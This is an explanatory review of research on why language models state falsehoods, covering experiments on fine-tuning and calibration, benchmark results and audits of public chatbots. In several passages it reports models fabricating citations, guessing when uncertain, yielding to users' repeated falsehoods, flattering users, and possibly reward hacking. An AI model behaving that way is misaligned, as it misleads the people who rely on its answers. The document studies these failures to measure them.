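Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which facts a model had learned by inventing people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these biographies before fine-tuning and held back the others. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as university, were about people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had already learned about. Its accuracy on real facts from Wikipedia also fell. Even a few new facts substantially reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning data included no facts of the same kind that the model had already learned.

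As errors increased, the model used the person's name less when answering. Adding a small number of known facts at the end of training restored its attention to the name and removed many of the errors. This suggests that weaker attention to the name causes the errors, but the extra training could also have helped in other ways.

### Post-training and confidence

Post-training is also known to make models less well calibrated, but the GPT-4 charts did not show whether they become too cautious or too confident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) investigated this with open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are "Paris", for example, the confidence is 70%.

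Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many of the post-trained models were not, and those were typically overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences.

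They explain this by saying that an overconfident model can reduce its pretraining loss by lowering its confidence. Supervised fine-tuning keeps that loss, but preference training does not. Preference training may still do more damage, but *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration too. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than complete certainty, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset in that study.

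Post-trained models also receive their questions in a different format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from that of training. They tested six pairs of base and post-trained models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted the answer options into ten groups by the confidence the model gave them and calculated the expected calibration error:

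calibration error = sum of (share of options in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|) over all groups

If a model is 90% confident in half of the options but right on only 70% of them, and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its error is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. The averages over the six pairs were:

| Version and format | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
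| Post-trained model, plain text | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Training therefore caused most of the harm, and the chat format added a little. On this test, post-training made wrong answers rarer but also made the models' confidence a less reliable guide to which answers were wrong. The test does not let models abstain, so it cannot show whether post-training also makes them less likely to decline to answer.

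In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the post-trained models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. They changed only whether the answer appeared as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes miscalibration to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human preferences to agree with the user. Sycophancy would raise confidence in the user's answers instead, so it cannot explain this result.

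### Facts a model knows but does not use

A model can also give a false answer when it has learned the true one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but cannot recall (lost keys). The strongest of the 13 models tested had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. Reasoning before answering reduced this to 11% or 12%. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and was more common for less popular facts. This share depends on the facts tested, and questions about strangers' birthdays would produce many more errors from facts the model never stored. Still, failed recall helps explain why models make more errors than the minimum that the theory derives from missing facts.

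Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined one way that recall might fail, which is that a common association overrides the facts of the question. One of their examples asks whether a certain physicist is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, and the decisive clue is that this person did not come up with special relativity. Texts about relativity mention Einstein so often that a model may choose him despite the "not". In simplified form, their theory states that

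p(tempting answer) / p(right answer) ≥ about (frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the right one)

When the wording of a question does not help the model choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, the choice depends on how common each association is in the training text. If the tempting association is 20 times as common, the wrong answer is at least about 20 times as likely as the right one. This is an extreme case, and the models in the experiment chose correctly most of the time.

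The main test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists except for one decisive fact. Hu and colleagues asked every question once with only the two names and once with full profiles of both scientists. They also asked two questions, without the profiles, about how the decisive fact applied to each scientist. A model that answered both correctly apparently had the facts needed to answer the main question. None of the models could search the web.

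| Model | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Names-only errors when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
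| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% |

Providing the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare two people when given the facts. Without the profiles, they often failed to use facts that they could state when asked directly. For Claude with low reasoning, 61% of errors were of this kind. Some of the correct answers to the separate questions may have been guesses, but both answers were wrong for at most 5.5% of any model's errors. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all.

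The evidence that common associations cause the errors is weaker. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred names they had seen often. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as those between a person and an institution or an award. They could not check this because, without access to the models' training text, they could not count how often any association occurred.

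Another 500 questions describe everyday choices in which the wording contains the decisive fact. In a similar example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the 500 questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%. These errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge. The rankings between companies are unreliable because Gemini helped write the scientist questions and GPT wrote the everyday ones. However, models from all four companies made both kinds of error.

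### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model could avoid many false answers if it had a usable signal that a name was unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found such a signal in models' hidden states in 2024. Altering the signal could make a chat model decline questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones, which shows that the signal affects the reply and is not just correlated with it.

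But a model may recognize a chemist's name and still give the wrong year for her birth. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) points out that such errors should be harder to detect than those about unknown people. The study therefore trained probes to predict whether the model would recall a particular fact about a person or thing. Work on Polish models has continued in the same direction. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separates familiarity with a name from the reliability of facts about it, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree.

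Naboulsi looked for a signal of fake references in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after post-training. A probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements separated other statements of that kind very well, but did no better than chance at telling fake references from real ones. On questions it had not seen, a probe trained on references rated a randomly chosen fake reference above a randomly chosen real one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for question difficulty scored only 52%, so the signal did not just reflect how hard the question was.

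The prediction that such a signal exists therefore held only in part. The general probe, which was the main test, failed, and Naboulsi lacked the computing power to test the 70-billion-parameter model named in the registration. The successful probe shows that the model contains information about fabrication, but not that the model uses this information when it writes.

The scientist questions show how limited these signals can be. Hu and colleagues tried three detectors that read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, and the detectors ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 57% to 66% of the time. When a model confuses two familiar scientists, there may be no unfamiliar name to detect.

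### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The best-supported causes are those that researchers changed directly. Fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it forget similar ones, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Asking post-trained models for references makes them invent more references, and telling a model that an answer is its own makes it more confident in that answer.

The evidence that post-training causes overconfidence and fake references is also good, because the base and post-trained versions share the same pretraining. But post-training changes the examples, the objective and the format together, so these comparisons don't show which change is responsible. The profiles in the scientist test show that access to facts matters, but they would help equally whether a model had never stored a fact or had failed to recall it.

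The claim that misleading associations cause made-up answers is largely inferred from the pattern of errors. Testing it directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one on text where an association is common and the other on text where it is rare. These experiments also don't directly test the argument that grading rewards guessing, because none of them changed the reward. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Settling that question would require training copies of one model with different penalties for citing references that do not exist.

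## Benchmarks: how often answers are wrong, and whether larger and newer models err less

Most of the experiments on causes used small models and questions that researchers designed to provoke one kind of error, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots err in general. Benchmarks put the same questions to many models, so researchers can compare small models with large ones and old models with new ones. The earliest comparisons suggested that larger models were less truthful. Later ones show that newer models answer many more questions correctly, but some are more likely than older models to guess instead of declining to answer, while others are less likely to.

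### When larger models did worse

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was for example 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

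Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model predicts its training text better, so it is more likely to repeat misconceptions that are common in that text. The larger models did better than the small ones on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, which supports this explanation.

Two features of the test made the result look worse for large models. A reply counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed, and small models gave more of these uninformative replies. Lin and colleagues also dropped many of the questions that the largest GPT-3 model had answered correctly in a trial, which lowered that model's score. They did not use GPT-J to select questions, so the selection does not easily explain why GPT-J did worse than a smaller related model.

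The trend ended when developers added post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after post-training. Post-training is well suited to correcting misconceptions because the training text usually also contains the correct answer, and the people who rate answers can look it up.

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and tasks that involved rearranging information. They classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that it did not answer the question. Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers but seldom avoided a question. When they failed, they tended to give a plausible wrong answer, whereas an older model would have given no usable answer. The researchers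 found no level of difficulty low enough for a model to make no errors.

The study counted off-topic replies as avoidance, so the older models were not always openly declining to answer when they avoided a question. Readers can at least tell from such a reply that something has gone wrong. The newest models in the study were from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and few people use them now.

### How long a finding lasts

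Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding expired if the value is 0.2 or less.

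| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Fake citations, miscounted letters, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Invented software packages, false answers in niche domains |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference, models' preference for their own writing |

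Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, so this is good evidence that newer models err less on many tasks that earlier models failed. But the verdicts describe a trend across models, so an effect can persist after its finding has expired, and can still be strong in some models.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely made up citations, although some other models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the work, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models have a fake citation rate at or close to zero.

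Differences in models and measurement may explain why this seems to conflict with Naboulsi's experiment, in which 74% of replies from post-trained models contained a fake reference when the prompt asked for at least two. Its main models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, date from 2024 and are much smaller than the best current ones. The two studies also count different things, since Naboulsi's measure treats a reply with ten references as a failure even if only one is fake.

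The improvement fits the statistical theory of false answers, because most publications appear many times in the training text. Facts in niche domains appear less often, and errors about them have decreased but still occur. Chatbots also invent software packages less often, but these inventions remain a risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that chatbots tend to make up.

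The retests may somewhat overstate how much newer models have improved. Developers know about widely cited failures and can train models to avoid them, and the original prompts may now be in the training text. A model could then pass the famous test and still fail on a similar task. Widely cited findings also tend to be striking, and striking effects often shrink when someone repeats the test, even if nothing has changed.

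Rare errors can still add up when many people use the models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections of research. By a conservative estimate, papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Such references increased sharply after researchers began to use language models, and they were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. They came from models in use up to 2025, so they do not contradict the low error rates of models from late 2026.

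Published research is slow to reflect such changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models, most of them journal articles, and found that the median model was already 15.6 months old when the study appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the studies tested a model at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Queen and Zou found that most of their 50 findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Readers who see an error rate in a new journal article should therefore first check which model produced it.

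Developers publish more recent figures, but these are harder to compare. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites a report that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions that resembled real use and involved web search. It also warns that such comparisons mix changes in the model with changes in the prompts, tools and test.

### AA-Omniscience: knowing more and guessing less

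A benchmark that gives points only for correct answers rewards guessing, so its scores cannot show whether a newer model knows more or merely guesses more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure both whether a model can recall a fact and whether it abstains when it cannot. The first version had 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering.

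Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definitions of its three main measures, which amount to the following:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of abstaining. In results from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and, as The Decoder reported, a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures add up to more than 100% because only accuracy is a share of all questions.

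A model can even have a higher hallucination rate than another and give fewer wrong answers. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 21 |
| Partial answers and abstentions | 15 | 49 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 15% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate | 15/30 = 50% | 21/70 = 30% |
| Net score | 55 | 9 |

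Model A is more likely to guess when it lacks the correct answer, but it answers so many more questions correctly that its users see fewer false answers. The hallucination rate describes only how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer. How often a chatbot will be wrong is measured by the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, which depends on what people ask.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set, removing questions it had made public and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new version as a result. Across 86 models, net scores on the new version's public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the public ones.

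Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have since taken first and second place for accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

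Any two of the measures determine the third, as well as the share of all questions that a model got wrong. For example, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. In the table, "about" marks calculated figures. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from the older question set.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
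|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | 13 | 88% | about 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 54 | 11% | about 5% |

Carbon scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on this measure of knowledge, although it faced harder questions. The main difference is that it mostly stopped guessing. It gave no answer or only a partial one to about 37% of the questions, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1. This is strong evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument that a developer can greatly reduce false answers without first teaching the model all the missing facts, but it does not show what Google changed.

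Which of the two newer models is more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would be the better choice because it gives more right answers. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. The net score deducts a full point for each wrong answer. For medical or legal questions, the penalty should probably be higher still.

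Newer models do not always hallucinate less. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models' net scores are now well above zero, but for some of them, much of the gain came from greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

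A small model can also have a low hallucination rate. If it abstained on 99 of every 100 questions that it could not answer correctly, and got the other one wrong, its rate would be 1%, however little it knew. A small model could thus be safer than a large one in Zhou and colleagues' sense, but only by leaving most of the difficult questions unanswered.

The benchmark is a limited measure of everyday errors because its questions are difficult and it tests facts that the model has stored, while many chatbots can search the web. A few of the results also combine two models. Claude Fable 5 sent 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, and the entries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 include a similar fallback.

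Since October 2026, AA-Omniscience has made up 15% of the overall index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change, but the weight is small, and accuracy still counts twice as much as avoiding hallucination.

### False answers in other languages

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used estimates from 30 languages to examine whether chatbots state more falsehoods in languages with little training text, which AA-Omniscience does not show. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions about Wikipedia articles in the 30 languages, and 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters gave long answers. There was too much text for people to check, so a program compared the answers with the articles and marked the tokens that appeared to be false.

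The program makes mistakes, and the estimate corrects for them:

hallucination rate = (precision × tokens marked as false) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are false, and recall is the share of false tokens that the program marks. If the program marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, about 600 of the marked tokens are false. These are three-quarters of all the false tokens, so about 800 of the 10,000 tokens, or 8%, are false.

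Averaged over all the languages, the models' rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. A long answer can contain a few false words among many true ones, so a rate of 10% does not mean that one answer in ten is wrong. Surprisingly, the amount of text in a language, measured by its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia, did not predict the rate. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%.

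Differences in answer length may explain why this result appears to contradict both the statistical theory and M-GATE, where a language's share of Common Crawl correlated closely with how well models translated. The models wrote shorter answers in the languages they had learned less well. A short answer can leave out the details most likely to be false, so the rate per token could stay low even though the model had learned less. The measure also ignores how much of the question an answer covers and whether its grammar is correct.

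The questions also differed between languages, because they came from each language's own Wikipedia. If the Sindhi articles covered better-known subjects than the Hebrew ones, the Sindhi questions would have been easier.

The detection program is another source of doubt, because it was trained on machine translations from English. In the five languages for which ul Islam and colleagues had human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 59% and 73%. For the other 25, they estimated its performance from errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. They defend this by showing that the two methods gave similar rates in the five languages (a correlation of 0.83). But all five have plenty of training text, so the method may not work for Sindhi. Noise in the estimates would also hide a real relationship between the rate and the amount of text. The study is therefore weak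 evidence that false answers are equally common in all languages, but it does show that nobody should assume the rate from the amount of text alone.

Overall, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated significantly less than those with 1.7 to 3 billion. The gap was clear in the Llama and Qwen families, but the larger Gemma model did slightly worse than the smaller one, and the two sizes of EuroLLM did not differ significantly. Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more often, with a correlation of 0.88. One explanation is that a small model has to divide its capacity among more languages. But developers who support many languages also use different data and methods from the others, and the comparison involves only a few models.

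All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. Queen and Zou list some findings that have since stopped holding, including that models tended to leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The benchmarks so far ask hard questions, and most count each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Other prompts involve simple arithmetic, strict instructions about wording, or questions that rest on a false assumption. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

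The benchmark uses three kinds of measure:

- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that are right.
- **pass@4** counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.
- **pass^4** counts it as solved only if all four attempts are right.

The family version of pass^4 is stricter because the model has to succeed on all four attempts at each of four related prompts, which makes 16 replies. It therefore comes close to measuring consistency.

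The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1. They reached 100% on the family version of pass@4, so every family was within their ability. On the family version of pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance of success on every attempt is:

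four attempts: 0.97^4 = 0.89, or 89%

sixteen attempts: 0.97^16 = 0.61, or 61%

The average of 85.8% is far above 61%, so the errors are not randomly distributed. At an error rate of 3%, a family's 16 replies contain 0.48 errors on average. If all of these errors occur in the 14.2% of families that a model fails, failed families average about 3.4 wrong replies out of 16. The models therefore answer most easy tasks reliably but fail about a fifth of the time on a few.

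A single test can mislead anyone who relies on a chatbot to repeat a task, because the chatbot will usually give a right answer even on a task where it often fails. Trying again can produce the right answer, but only someone who can recognise that answer will know which attempt to keep.

The scores probably understate how well models answer easy questions in general, because the test questions were selected for causing failures. When writing the original prompts, Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Burkert and colleagues selected their grammar sentences in a similar way, which affected the scores even more.

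Most of the failures also had little to do with language or stored facts, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If that share held for a top model with a 3% error rate, only about 0.8% of its replies would be wrong for other reasons. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The benchmark is strong evidence that models can fail inconsistently at tasks within their ability, but weaker evidence of how often a chatbot misstates a fact in a text conversation.

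### When the user repeats a falsehood

In all of these tests, each question is a separate conversation. In a longer conversation, a model also responds to the user's claims, which can change its answer even though the facts are the same. A 2026 University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* examined how models respond when a user keeps repeating a false statement or argues for it more and more forcefully. The study tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, according to University of Arizona News.

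GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the repeated falsehoods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so whether a user got a correct answer depended on when they asked. All seven were easier to mislead about obscure topics. The researchers infer that more training text on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. This is plausible, since it takes less pressure to change an answer that the model only weakly favors, but obscure topics can differ from familiar ones in other ways.

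DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most easily persuaded when the user argued, but this may reflect a scoring problem, because much of the result came from sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time the researchers gave them a second chance. A model that changes its answer under pressure can therefore have the correct fact available, like the models in the scientist test that failed to use facts they could state.

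Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, argues that the same weaknesses have remained unfixed over the study's three years. The study cannot support that conclusion about current chatbots, because the newest model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Queen and Zou retested newer models and found that these models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but that their praise had come to depend more on what the user prefers. A current chatbot may therefore stick to a fact the user disputes and still overpraise an essay the user likes.

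## Audits of chatbots in public use

The public uses chatbots as finished products. The company decides which model answers, adds its own instructions and often lets the model search the web, and it can change any of this at any time. Benchmarks usually leave most of this out. Auditors instead test the products by asking about things people need to know, such as a tax allowance or the date of an election. Their published failure rates range from 19% to 90%, and much of that variation comes from how they chose the questions and marked the answers.

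### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The audit covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Fact checkers marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with their own answers. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists the five marking criteria.

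| Criterion | What the fact checkers look for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | True claims, nothing made up, and a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, open uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning where it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
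| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation |

Consistency, as defined here, does not require correct answers. A chatbot that gives the same outdated benefit rate for ten weeks is consistent, although it fails on factuality and timeliness. If the government changes the rate in week five, a good chatbot has to change its answer.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. In the most serious errors, they presented old information as current, missed a change of policy, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. For example, voters need photo ID in a UK general election but not in an election to the Scottish Parliament, so an unqualified "yes" is correct only for the general election.

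In errors like these, the chatbot's answer was once true or is true somewhere else, unlike a made-up birthday. Web pages may have repeated an old rule for years before a new one replaced it, so a model that relies on its training text will tend to give the old rule. Adding more text from the same years would only add more copies of the old rule.

The models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of them a model stopped giving a coherent answer. An answer can change from one day to the next because sampling picked different words, a web search returned different pages, or the company updated the product. Asking the same question daily shows that the answer changed but not why.

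Repeated audits catch errors that a single test would miss. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An auditor who asks every day for ten weeks can expect about seven wrong answers and has only a 0.06% chance (0.9^70) of seeing none. However, 22 questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general, since each one makes up 4.5% of the test.

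An earlier trial by Full Fact (2026) gave worse results. Several models repeated misinformation about fake images, wars and royal quarrels, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. The questions were about false claims circulating at the time, and there are few reliable pages about such claims at first. The difference between the two sets of results is therefore probably due more to the questions than to any improvement in the chatbots.

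### Money

In September 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots give wrong answers to most financial questions, based on tests by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms. Saturn therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public chatbots fall short. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax to 18 models, five times each. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Saturn left one retired model out of the headline figures, and the other 17 failed on 57% of their answers.

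| | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 models | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |

An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so an answer could fail without saying anything false. If an answer needs five items and a chatbot has an independent 90% chance of including each, it passes 59% of the time (0.9^5). If it needs ten, it passes 35% of the time. A chatbot would therefore score much worse on complicated questions even if it were equally reliable on every item.

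Saturn's 57% failure rate is much higher than the share of answers in which it found false statements, because 55.5% of the failures were omissions. Those omissions amount to about 32% of all answers, so at most about 25% of answers failed for some other reason, such as a wrong figure. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or a little over 1% of all answers. Omissions can still do harm, since a saver who isn't told about a deadline may miss it.

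The consumer group Which? also tested chatbots on money questions and scored them higher, from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The two tests do not contradict each other, because Which? measured overall accuracy, whereas Saturn's 43% is the share of answers with nothing missing. In the Which? test, ChatGPT recommended a savings product that does not exist and sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

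### Elections and news

The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and Replika before the 2026 Scottish election. It found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Some answers gave the wrong election date or ID rules, and others invented a candidate and an expenses scandal. Demos did all its testing on one day, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Electoral Hallucinations*, so an unusual day for one service could have affected the result. The 34.1% figure also includes Replika, which people mostly use as a companion.

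Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed only because of bias or poor sources. People can reasonably disagree about bias. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that a journalist asked the chatbots for comment and they wrote that the researchers were presenting their own biases as expertise. A chatbot will write such a complaint for anyone who asks, so it is not evidence against the study. The 36% figure is easier to defend because checking a fact, such as a date, does not depend on the checker's politics.

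The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on elections, judged the chatbots more favourably. Its researchers found the answers to voters' questions technically accurate but incomplete. The chatbots often relied on crowdsourced websites and did not direct voters to official ones. Many of these accurate answers would have failed under Saturn's rules.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current events. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, they used seven criteria, including accuracy, impartiality, context and the attribution of sources. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Tech.co reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content contained a wrong statement, number or date.

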